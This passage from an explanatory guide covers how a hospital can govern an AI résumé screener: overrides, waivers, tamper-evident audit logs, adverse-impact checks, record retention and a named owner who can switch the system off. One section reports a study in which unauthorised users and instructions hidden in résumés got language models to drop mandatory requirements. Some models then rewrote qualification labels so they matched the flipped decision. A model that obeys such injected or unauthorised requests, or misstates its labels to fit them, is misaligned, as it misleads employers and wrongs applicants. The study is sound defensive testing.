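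| Waiving a criterion | An applicant did ten years of payroll on paper, and the HR manager lets her through without software experience | Only the decision, with a waiver attached | The criterion is too strict |
| Deciding on grounds outside the criteria | A recruiter declines an applicant who meets every criterion because he lives 60 miles away | Only the decision | The list is incomplete, or the recruiter is biased |

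A recruiter could disguise one kind of override as another. If she dislikes an applicant, she can say his payroll experience is "unclear". The hospital can make this harder by requiring her to cite a line of the résumé whenever she changes a label. If no line supports the change, she probably wants a waiver or is relying on something outside the criteria.

Decisions based on grounds outside the role criteria need the most scrutiny, because the recruiter is applying an unwritten criterion. She may have a good reason, such as knowing that the applicant forged a reference in an earlier application. But a reason like "wouldn't fit in" can hide prejudice. The hospital could require a second person to approve these decisions, and add any sound reasons to the next version of the criteria.

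### Why a waiver must not change the label

Storing a waiver as "criterion met" gets the applicant the same interview, so it can look like a harmless shortcut.

Suppose the payroll software criterion would have excluded 12 otherwise eligible applicants over a year, and the HR manager waived it for six of them. If the record shows six waivers, reviewers will find at the annual review that the hospital ignored its own requirement half the time, which is a strong reason to drop it. If someone instead changed those six labels to "present", reviewers will find a criterion that excluded six people and never needed an exception.

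When the hospital compares the software's labels with its recruiters' findings, the false labels will also make the software look wrong in six cases where it was right. And if one of the other six applicants complains that the hospital interviewed people with no more software experience than she had, the record will wrongly show that they had more.

### When staff ask the model for an exception

Some screeners let staff type requests to the model, so the model may have to decide who can make exceptions. Roy and colleagues tested this in their second study, using 56 résumés for the same 14 jobs and four models. Half the résumés met the requirements and half lacked three of them. A user asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, but had no authority to make that request.

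When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65% of the time. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt either forbade all users to change the rules or listed which users could. Marking the user's text to distinguish it from the employer's instructions reduced compliance to about 1%.

A model that refused every request would do well on the unauthorised requests but block legitimate waivers, so the evaluation also included requests from authorised users. With permission rules and marked text, three of the four models complied with every authorised request, and all four complied with these far more often than with unauthorised ones. GPT-OSS-120B refused every unauthorised request, including those from users who falsely claimed to be the administrator.

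Instructions hidden in résumés also influenced most of the models when the prompt had no protection against them. The protections worked much better for some models than for others.

The model's decision flipped in 93 of the 2,191 cases where its ordinary decision conflicted with the improper request. In all 93, the justification had a new problem, such as a qualification changing from "not met" to "met" when the résumé hadn't changed. Of the 2,098 cases where the decision held, only 8 had a new problem in the justification.

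The figure of 93 out of 93 is less surprising than it looks. If the résumé and the rule haven't changed, a reversed decision must conflict with one of them, unless the original decision was wrong. Where the conflict appears matters to the hospital because it affects how easily someone can find the error. Anyone comparing the decision with the labels will notice if the model reversed only the decision. If the model also changed the labels, they will match the decision, and only someone who reads the source lines will find the error.

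Even a 1% compliance rate is too high for a rule about who may waive a requirement. Roy and colleagues say that the application, and not only the prompt, has to check who the user is and enforce the permissions. The simplest design for the hospital keeps exceptions away from the model. The model labels the résumé, the system stores the labels, and the HR manager enters any waiver in a separate field that only her account can open. This wouldn't stop her from waiving a criterion for her nephew, but the record would show that she had done it. The experiment didn't test misuse by authorised users.

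### One applicant's record

This is a complete record for the applicant with ten years of payroll work on paper.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Number 217, received 3 November 2026 at 21:14; original PDF and converted text |
| System | Name and dated release of the model; prompt version 7; all settings |
| Criteria | Payroll family, version 2 |
| Label: two years of paid payroll work | Present; line 12, "Wages clerk, January 2014 to March 2024" |
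| Label: tax and pension deductions | Unclear; line 14, "worked out stoppages for 60 staff" |
| Label: payroll software | Absent; line 15, "all wages kept by hand in ledgers" |
| Label: rotating shifts (preferred) | Present; line 16, "day and night shifts" |
| Label: payroll qualification (preferred) | Absent; read 2 of 2 pages; nearest match, line 22, "evening class in bookkeeping" |
| What the reviewer saw | Full résumé and source lines from 10:42; labels from 10:47, after she had entered her own findings; no overall score |
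| Reviewer's findings | Deductions present, because "stoppages" means deductions from pay; agrees with the other four labels |
| Waiver | Payroll software; label stays "absent"; the HR manager, D. Marsh, approved it at 11:30 because new clerks learn the package in a week |
| Action | Invite to interview |
| Person and time | R. Osei, recruiter, 4 November 2026 at 11:34 |

An employer could easily leave what the reviewer saw out of the audit record, but without it nobody can tell whether she agreed with a label, copied it or never noticed it. The recorded times show that R. Osei entered her findings before the labels appeared, so her agreement with four of them is some evidence that those four were right.

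The system entry needs the model's dated release because vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name. The hospital also has to store the labels, because it can't run the résumé again if the vendor has since withdrawn the model.

Recruiters' reasons for overriding the system should be specific enough for someone else to disagree with. A reviewer can check whether "stoppages means deductions" is correct, but "strong candidate" could appear on any application. If recruiters override the system on eight of 400 applications and spend two minutes on each reason, writing the reasons takes only 16 minutes in total.

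The hospital should also make sure it can export the record from the vendor's software. In the Workday case, the court refused to order the company to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and sits in accounts that Workday isn't free to open. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) concludes that an employer needs to be able to show which AI features it switched on, what criteria it set and why. A hospital will struggle to do that if it discovers after a complaint that its contract doesn't let it export old labels.

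### Protecting the record from later changes

A manager who learns of a complaint may be tempted to change the record to make it look better. The usual protection is an append-only log, in which users can add entries but not change or delete them. If R. Osei realises that she chose the wrong applicant, she adds a correction that refers to the first entry, and both remain visible.

An administrator may still be able to edit the underlying database. The hospital can make such edits detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. The hospital calculates a code for each entry and then links the codes in a chain:

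$$h_n = H(f_n,\; h_{n-1})$$

Here *f*ₙ is the code of entry *n*, *H* is the hash function, and *h*ₙ is the link, which depends on that entry and every earlier one. If someone alters entry 217 of 400, the stored links from 217 onwards no longer match the entries.

An administrator with enough access could recalculate all of those links. The hospital can make this detectable by sending the latest link every evening to someone outside the department, such as its auditor. If anyone later changes an older entry and recalculates the links, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy.

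This only proves that an entry hasn't changed since that evening. If a recruiter enters a false reason at 11:34, the chain will preserve it. It also can't show an override that nobody entered, so the software must create an entry automatically whenever a decision differs from the output.

### What a 2% override rate means

Suppose the recruiters correct the software's labels on eight of the 400 applications, an override rate of 2%. The software may make few errors, or it may make many that the recruiters miss. If recruiters never overturn a correct result, then:

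$$\text{override rate} = e \times c$$

where *e* is the share of applications the software gets wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that recruiters catch. An error rate of 2% with every error caught gives an override rate of 2%. So does an error rate of 10% with one error in five caught. In the first case no errors remain after the review. In the second, the software made 40 errors and 32 are still there.

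Planted errors can distinguish the two cases because they give an estimate of *c*. Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors in invented applications over several vacancies, and its override rate on real applications stays at 2%.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | Estimated error rate of the software | Errors left in 400 applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 2.1% | Fewer than 1 |
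| 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% | About 32 |

These estimates are rough. A result of 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate between 10% and 34%, which would put the software's error rate between 6% and 20%. That whole range is well above 2%, so the hospital would still know it had a problem. The method also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are more obvious, the hospital will overestimate the share of real errors its recruiters catch.

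Recruiters also overturn correct labels, so a colleague should recheck the eight overrides without knowing who made them. If only six were justified, the hospital should use 1.5% in the calculation instead of 2%. The calculation should exclude waivers and decisions made on outside grounds, because neither means that the software made a mistake.

The average can also hide differences between recruiters. If each of the two recruiters handled 200 applications and one made all eight corrections, her rate is 4% and her colleague's is zero. This may be because they received different applications, but the hospital should find out.

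### What happened when managers overruled a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of 15 firms is the best-known evidence on whether managers should make exceptions. The firms' job test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available, and they adjusted for the number of exceptions possible in each applicant pool.

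Introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. More exceptions were linked to shorter stays, even among managers with similar applicant pools. Green applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

The finding is a good argument against letting recruiters decide on grounds outside the criteria whenever they like. Some exceptions may still have been excellent, because the finding is about an average. The study also didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways that affected how long people stayed.

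The study provides even less evidence about corrections. The managers were choosing between applicants whose test results they already had, not fixing errors in those results. A recruiter who points out that a screener missed the second page of a résumé is correcting a factual error, not replacing a validated prediction with her intuition. A hospital that cited this study to discourage all overrides would also discourage these corrections, which are the overrides it most needs.

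### Checking selection rates

The records also let the hospital check for adverse impact. Suppose 220 of its 400 applicants belong to one group and 180 to another, and 26 of the first group and 14 of the second get interviews. The selection rates are 11.8% and 7.8%:

$$\frac{14/180}{26/220} = \frac{0.078}{0.118} \approx 0.66$$

US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The hospital's ratio of 0.66 is well below 0.8, but this doesn't prove discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 wouldn't rule it out.

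These numbers are so small that moving two of the 40 interviews from the first group to the second would change the rates to 10.9% and 8.9% and the ratio to 0.81. If the hospital had chosen all 40 people at random, the second group would have received 18 interviews on average. Its actual 14 is 1.3 standard deviations below that, and a random draw would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in four. American courts have often looked for a gap of two or three standard deviations. Under the 1978 guidelines, too, a low ratio might not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

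The hospital still shouldn't dismiss this result. If the same rates continued over ten similar vacancies, 260 of 2,200 applicants from the first group would advance and 140 of 1,800 from the second. The ratio would remain 0.66, but the gap would be more than four standard deviations. The hospital should therefore compare the groups within each vacancy and then combine the results across the role family, so that a change in who applies doesn't distort the total.

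Large vendors have enough data to find such gaps quickly. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one hiring platform. The platform's recommendations disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every group at the same rate. That is about 1% of all applications, a difference few employers would notice in their own results.

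The audit record can help identify which step caused a low ratio. Suppose 50 applicants in the first group (22.7%) and 40 in the second (22.2%) have "present" labels on all three required criteria. Those rates are almost equal, so the gap probably arose later, in the preferred criteria, the waivers or the recruiters' decisions. If the gap already appears in the labels, the hospital should check both the software's accuracy and whether the criteria are necessary.

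Finding the individual applicants who lost out is harder. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each applicant again after replacing protected characteristics, and details closely linked to them, with those of the favoured group, and having a person review any decision that changes. On census data about income, reviewing the 5% of decisions that this method ranked highest found 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 6% when group membership guided the review. But the study counted a decision as harmful if it changed in this same test, so the result mostly shows that the method ranks its own findings well. The method can also miss details that reveal a protected characteristic if nobody thought to replace them.

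### Who enforces the guideline

The federal government now does little to enforce adverse-impact law. After the April 2025 executive order, the EEOC told its staff in September to close charges based only on adverse impact, according to press reports. It also removed its guidance on AI in hiring that year, according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). The hospital is therefore less likely to face a federal investigation, but its ratio of 0.66 could still come up in a private lawsuit or a state inquiry.

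New York City requires some employers to publish such ratios. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to have had an independent bias audit within the past year, post a summary online and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.66 and keep using the tool.

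Compliance appears to be weak. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted report doesn't use such a tool, has concluded that the law doesn't cover it, or is breaking the law.

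The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A hospital whose recruiters open every application could plausibly decide that it uses the tool's labels in none of these ways and that the tool is therefore not covered.

Enforcement hasn't resolved the ambiguity. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% went to the wrong place.

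Local Law 144 relies on employers to decide whether it applies to them. If the hospital decides that the law doesn't apply, it should write down why and keep that explanation with the audit record.

### How long employers must keep records

| Rule | What employers or vendors must keep | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatically generated logs under their control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
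| US federal rules for private employers | Applications and other hiring records | One year, or until a discrimination charge is resolved |
| California's 2025 civil rights rules | Applications, selection criteria and data from automated systems | Four years |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the vendor and the employer monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the employer, respectively, to keep the logs they control. These duties have been postponed to December 2027.

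The Act lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition. A résumé screener's logs could meet Article 12 without showing which label a recruiter changed or why. The fourth control is therefore stricter about what must be recorded, though it sets no retention period of its own.

California's rules go further on both. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and extended the retention period from two years to four. *AI and Employee Data* (2026) explains that the four years run from the date of the record or of the personnel action, whichever is later. If the hospital were in California and rejected an applicant on 4 November 2026, it would have to keep her records until November 2030.

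The rules cover any computational process that "facilitates human decision making", so careful human review doesn't exempt the hospital. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the definition of the data that employers must keep, which includes the system's inputs, its outputs and the data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. That probably covers the hospital's test résumés as well as its applicants' labels.

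California also makes evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or to the employer's defence. The text that Data Protection Report quotes doesn't order anyone to test, though The Legal 500 describes the rule as requiring employers to prove they tested their tools. Under the quoted text, a hospital that skipped the tests wouldn't break this rule, but it would have a weaker defence. The quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results also count, so a bad result that the hospital ignored could hurt it more than help it.

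### What applicants can see

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer's decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't entitle applicants to the record itself. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, so the postponement of those duties may not cover it.

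Under the GDPR, applicants can already ask for a copy of their personal data and should normally receive it within a month. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. Recruiters' comments on a résumé are very likely to count too, so R. Osei should write every reason assuming the applicant will read it. In February 2025, the same court held that someone subject to a fully automated decision is entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

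American applicants generally have less access. Colorado's new law lets them see and correct some of their data, and a pending lawsuit may establish a broader right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring software company Eightfold in January 2026. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, they allege that the company uses hidden AI to collect sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. The information allegedly includes social media profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone read their applications.

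The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and background checks. If a score is a "consumer report" under that act, an employer must first tell applicants about it and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the score, the employer must give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute errors with the company that produced the score.

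The parties dispute whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which the act defines broadly as a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that the company builds software for employers and doesn't compile and sell dossiers, and that legislators should decide how to regulate such tools. The argument is most convincing for a program that reads only what applicants send to the employer. If the vendor adds information from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege, the service looks much more like a background check.

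Eightfold disputes much of the complaint. Its motion to dismiss, before the federal court since 9 July, was still undecided when Mondaq published *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. The article warns that a ruling for the plaintiffs could apply to applicants employers have already rejected, because it would describe a duty that employers already had. The hospital is at lower risk because its screener uses only the application. It should still confirm that the vendor adds no other information, and that it can produce any score or label an applicant is entitled to see.

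### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Keeping records for a long time helps applicants who sue and employers defending themselves, but it also creates a large store of personal information. If the hospital fills 50 jobs a year and each attracts 400 applicants, after four years it will hold 80,000 applications, nearly all from people it never hired. In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, a platform that handles McDonald's job applications, by guessing the password "123456". They reported that the flaws they found could have exposed up to 64 million records.

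European law requires employers to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A rejected applicant in Germany usually has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, and many employers there delete applications after about six months. Deleting them that early would break the rules in California. An employer that hires in both places therefore needs a separate retention period for each and shouldn't apply the longer one to both.

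The hospital needs to keep some parts of the record longer than others. The criteria, prompts, test results and selection counts contain little or no personal data, and the hospital needs them for years to see whether its screener is improving. The résumés, source lines and recruiters' comments are much more sensitive. The hospital could keep these until the legal period ends and any claim is settled, then delete them.

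An auditor can still verify the hash chain after this deletion because the chain uses only the entries' codes. Someone might guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against its code, so the software should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the code, and delete that number along with the entry. Nobody could then use the chain to identify the applicant.

Information about race, sex or disability needs the strictest separation. The hospital needs it to calculate a selection ratio, but a recruiter who sees it might act on it. Applicants could give it voluntarily on a separate form. The hospital would store the form under a code number, and only the person who runs the adverse-impact check could open it. Some applicants will decline, and the ratio will be less reliable if one group declines more often than another.

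The hospital also has to control other uses of old records. A vendor might offer to search them for candidates to fill new vacancies, or to train the next screener on past decisions. Either use could let a recruiter's mistaken comment from 2026 affect a 2029 decision about an applicant who never knew about the comment.

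## The named owner who approves the launch and can switch the system off

An audit record can reveal that a screener has started making mistakes, but someone still has to stop it. The fifth control makes one named owner responsible for this and for deciding whether the hospital starts using the system.

### How the owner differs from other roles

| Role | What they do | Why they aren't the owner |
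| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Decides on individual applications | She sees only her own cases, and as owner she would be judging her own work |
| Vendor | Builds and updates the software | It loses money if the hospital stops using the product |
| IT administrator | Controls the account that can disable the software | He can't tell whether a payroll label is right and has no say in hiring |
| Committee | Sets policy and gives advice | It may not meet until next month, and each member can assume that another is watching |

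The hospital's head of recruitment would be a reasonable choice, as long as her bonus doesn't depend on how many hours the screener saves. She needs to understand the jobs and be able to read a test result, but she doesn't need to know how a language model works. A committee can usefully question her decision to launch the system, but she should be able to switch it off without a vote. She also needs a deputy for holidays and illness, and the recruiters should always know which of the two is on duty.

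### What makes the power real

The owner needs to be able to switch the screener off without the vendor's consent. Suppose the screener labels 40 applications a day and the vendor answers support requests within two working days. If she has to file a request to stop it, the screener could label another 80 applications before anyone acts. She should be able to turn it off in the hospital's own settings or have the IT administrator cut its access to the applications.

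The owner also needs standing permission to switch the screener off without anyone's approval on the day. If she had to prove a fault first, the screener would keep running while she gathered the proof. Applicants can lose their chance at a job if the shutdown comes too late, which is worse than recruiters losing some hours to an unnecessary one. For the same reason, any recruiter should be able to pause the screener, but only the owner should be able to restart it.

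The off switch is of little use without a manual process to replace the screener. The screener saves recruiters three minutes on each of the 360 weaker applications, so switching it off adds 18 hours of work per vacancy. If the hospital fills about one job a week, that is roughly 72 hours a month. A hospital that cut its recruiting staff after buying the software might not have those hours, and the system's owner would be under pressure to leave it on even when it was faulty. The manual plan could include a later closing date or help from another department, but not rejecting people unread.

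### Where the duty comes from

The EU's AI Act divides the duty between vendors and employers. Under Article 14(4)(e) (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), vendors must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies and disregard its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't expressly require the stop to work without the vendor's help, but an overseer who has to wait two days for the vendor can hardly interrupt the system.

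The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)). Under Article 26(5), employers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the relevant authority. After a serious incident, they must inform the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

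Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement to December 2027 covers the part of the Act containing both articles. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, high-risk systems should help overseers decide when to intervene or stop the system.

American employers can use a voluntary framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for documented roles, for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for plans to handle failures in high-risk systems from other companies. It also calls for assigned responsibilities and working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a July 2025 White House plan told the agency to remove references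 to diversity, misinformation and climate change. That instruction doesn't target the deactivation provisions, but one provision on oversight roles is in the category about diversity and could change.

Neither text requires a single owner. Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons", in the plural, and the Act lets employers organise their own staff. The fifth control requires a single owner because, when several people can stop a system, each may wait for another to do it.

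### What "off" can mean

The owner can switch off the ranking alone, the extraction of claims, or the whole tool. Switching off extraction also stops the labels and the ranking, because both depend on it.

| What stops | When to use it | Applications in progress | People already rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | The labels are right but the order is wrong | Recruiters open the remaining applications in random order | Recruiters recheck everyone they declined while the order was wrong |
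| Extraction | The claims or labels are wrong | Recruiters read the original files against the written criteria | A second recruiter rereads every application rejected since the fault began |
| The whole tool | The tool sends refusals by itself, an intruder gets in, or nobody can locate the fault | Staff export the original files and continue outside the tool | Staff reopen every rejection that no person decided on, and reread the others if the output may have been wrong |

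Stopping the whole tool is the most disruptive option, especially if the screener is part of the applicant tracking system. The hospital might then be unable to receive applications, so it would need to accept them by email and extend the deadline for anyone who couldn't apply.

For a résumé screener, a safe state could mean that no application is lost, no refusal goes out, and every undecided case is in a person's queue. The off switch therefore has to hold scheduled refusal emails. It also has to remove existing labels from recruiters' screens, or recruiters will keep using them. The labels should stay in the audit record because the hospital will need them to identify who was affected.

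The hospital may have already filled all 40 interview places by the time rereading shows that it rejected the wrong people. Withdrawing invitations from applicants who did nothing wrong would be unfair, so the hospital should add places.

### A faulty update

Suppose the hospital has screened 160 of its 400 payroll applications when the vendor installs a new version of the model at 2 a.m. on a Monday. The new version no longer classifies "wages clerk" as a payroll job, so it marks two years of paid payroll work as "absent" for many experienced applicants.

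By Wednesday evening, the system has labelled another 120 applications. The recruiters have decided on 100 of these, declining 90 and choosing ten for interviews. Of the 90 declined applicants, 50 have received refusal emails. One recruiter has corrected nine of the false labels and the other has corrected eight, but each assumed hers were isolated mistakes. On Thursday morning they compare their corrections and call the owner.

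1. At 9:20, the owner stops extraction for every role family, because the same model also reads applications for other jobs. The IT administrator holds all outgoing refusals.
2. She tells the recruiters on other vacancies straight away, since they may be using faulty labels at that moment. She then informs the vendor, the HR director and the hospital's lawyer.
3. The audit record gives the model's release for each application, so by 10:00 she has a list of the 120 payroll applications that the new version labelled. She makes similar lists for the other vacancies.
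4. The recruiters reread all 120, each taking the other's cases. They start with the 50 people who have received refusals, because those applicants may be about to accept other jobs. At five minutes each, the work takes ten hours, or five per recruiter.
5. They find eight applicants whom they wrongly declined, five of whom have received refusals. The hospital writes to those five the same day to explain the error and puts all eight back into consideration.

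Rereading only the applications marked "absent" would be quicker, but the update may have caused other errors that nobody has noticed. The 160 earlier applications can keep their labels unless the record shows that the new version relabelled them. If the hospital hadn't recorded the release, it wouldn't know when the fault began and would have to reread everything since its last successful test.

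If the rereading would take weeks, the hospital should immediately tell all 50 that it is reviewing their applications. When it takes only a day or two, telling everyone mostly raises false hopes.

The owner should also check whether the error affected one group more than others. "Wages clerk" is an old-fashioned title, so many of the eight may be older applicants. If so, the error could amount to age discrimination, and once Article 26(5) applies, there would be a stronger reason to report it to the authorities.

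A daily count of labels could have revealed the fault on Monday evening. Suppose the system normally marks 30% of applicants "absent" on this criterion, or about 12 of 40 a day, and on Monday it marked 22. If the true rate were still 30%, a count that high would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand. NIST's *Manage*, part of its online guidance, recommends setting thresholds for deactivation in advance. The hospital could require the owner to investigate any count of 20 or more.

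The same guidance recommends preserving evidence, finding the root cause and setting criteria for returning the system to use. If the vendor restores the old version, the owner can restart the screener after confirming the release and running a short test. If the vendor supplies a corrected version instead, that is a new configured system and needs the full test. Until the screener restarts, the recruiters read the remaining 120 applications by hand.

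### The launch decision

The owner approves one configured system for one role family. It has to meet all of these conditions:

- Criteria: the numbered list and combining rule are complete before the first application arrives, and the system has passed the hospital's own test against marks set in advance.
- Human rejection: the software can't record or send a refusal until an identified person has opened the application and decided on it. In a trial, the recruiters have caught the required share of planted errors.
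- Source lines: every label in the test appears beside its passage or, for a missing qualification, beside an account of what the software read.
- Audit record: someone outside the recruiting team has reconstructed ten decisions, including an override and a waiver, from an exported copy alone.
- Owner: she has rehearsed every level of shutdown without the vendor's help, and the recruiters have finished a batch by hand.

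The hospital could rehearse the shutdown without warning, using 20 invented applications. The owner gives the order, and a colleague times how long the last label takes to disappear. All 20 applications should then be in the manual queue, and no refusal should have gone out. The rehearsal can also reveal problems, such as the only person with the password being on holiday, before they affect real applicants.

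The screener can be used if it meets these conditions, but the hospital may still be better off without it. Under NIST's framework, organisations should consider alternatives that don't use AI. If a role family attracts 30 applicants a year, reading all their résumés takes two and a half hours, and the tests would take far longer.

### Approving what the owner can't inspect

CIRAS's *HR Resume Screening System*, a training scenario from Iowa State University's industrial extension service, describes a harder launch decision. An HR department wants to buy a screener that scores applicants and flags the top 15% for possible interviews. The vendor trained its model on millions of general résumés and promises to cut recruiters' screening time by 60%, but it offers little documentation on bias and restricts audit access to the model's decisions. In a pilot on 500 past résumés, the software's shortlists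 were similar to those of the recruiters 78% of the time but missed several key candidates from a diversity programme.

The meaning of the 78% figure is unclear. If it means that the two shortlists had 78% of their names in common, they shared about 58 of 75 people. If it means that the software and the recruiters agreed on 78% of all 500 résumés, and the recruiters also shortlisted 15%, the lists shared only 20 of 75 names. By that second measure, picking 75 résumés at random would produce about 74.5% agreement, and a program that shortlisted nobody would score 85%. The owner can't tell which meaning is right without seeing the individual results.

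An owner can reasonably approve a model whose internal workings she can't inspect, because she can test how it behaves. Hardly anyone can explain a language model's output from its internal calculations, and often the vendor can't either. She needs to be able to submit her own test résumés, see every label with its source line, export the results and know when the model changes. NIST's guidance recommends testing other companies' systems in ways that provide transparency "without exposing proprietary algorithms", so a vendor can allow all of this and still protect its trade secrets.

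In the scenario, the restriction covers the model's decisions, which the owner has to check. She should refuse to launch the system unless the vendor changes its terms. The HR team hopes that calibration and human oversight will reduce bias, but a recruiter can't correct a score whose basis she can't see. The plan would also filter applicants before recruiters review them, so if nobody opened the other 85% of applications, it would break the rule that only a person can reject an applicant.

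### Changes that require a new test

Roy and colleagues list changes to the model, prompts, interface, screening rules and permissions as reasons to reassess a system. The hospital could add a few more:

| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New or updated model | Everything |
| New prompt or settings | All labels, plus resistance to hidden instructions and unauthorised requests |
| New or reworded criterion | All labels, because a change to one criterion can affect how the model reads the others |
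| New role family | Everything, with new test résumés and people who know the job |
| New screen or output format | Source lines and the recruiters' catch rate |
| New file converter | Scanned and multi-column résumés |
| New permissions | Waivers, unauthorised requests and the shutdown |
| New owner or deputy | The shutdown rehearsal |

Vendors may update a model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. As a backup, the hospital could run 20 test résumés with known labels every morning. If an update mislabels a quarter of résumés and the test set is representative, there is about a 0.3% chance that all 20 come back correct. The hospital should vary the set, because a test in which no résumé uses the words "wages clerk" would miss Monday's fault.

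An abandoned Amazon project illustrates why a retest must look beyond the known fault. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began building programs in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, the company realised that the programs marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges.

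Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but Dastin's sources said they could still discriminate in other ways. The programs also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, about two years after it discovered the bias. The sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

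### Whether the owner becomes a scapegoat

A named owner could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system she barely controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse.

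Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and others had designed the control room, but news reports blamed human error. Elish points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

The hospital could treat the screener's owner the same way. Suppose the vendor never announced Monday's update and the HR director had refused to pay for daily label counts. If a rejected applicant complained, the hospital could still name the owner as the person responsible. The owner's formal title could even make the blame seem fairer than it is.

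The usual reply is that responsibility must come with authority, information and time. The owner needs the authority to refuse a launch or order a shutdown without suffering for it. She also needs the test results, the daily counts, advance notice of updates, and time set aside for the role, perhaps half a day a week. If the hospital refuses any of these, she should record the refusal and withhold her approval, and the executive who refused should answer for what follows.

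The owner needs accurate information as well as the authority to switch the system off. The operators at Three Mile Island had the power to shut off the pumps and used it wrongly because their information was wrong. An owner without label counts might likewise stop a sound system partway through filling a vacancy or leave a faulty one running.

Even an owner who has all three may hesitate to shut down a system that her director bought and praised, and no written policy can fully remove that pressure. But leaving the role unnamed wouldn't protect anyone, because the blame would probably fall on the recruiter whose name is on the rejection, and she has even less control over the system.
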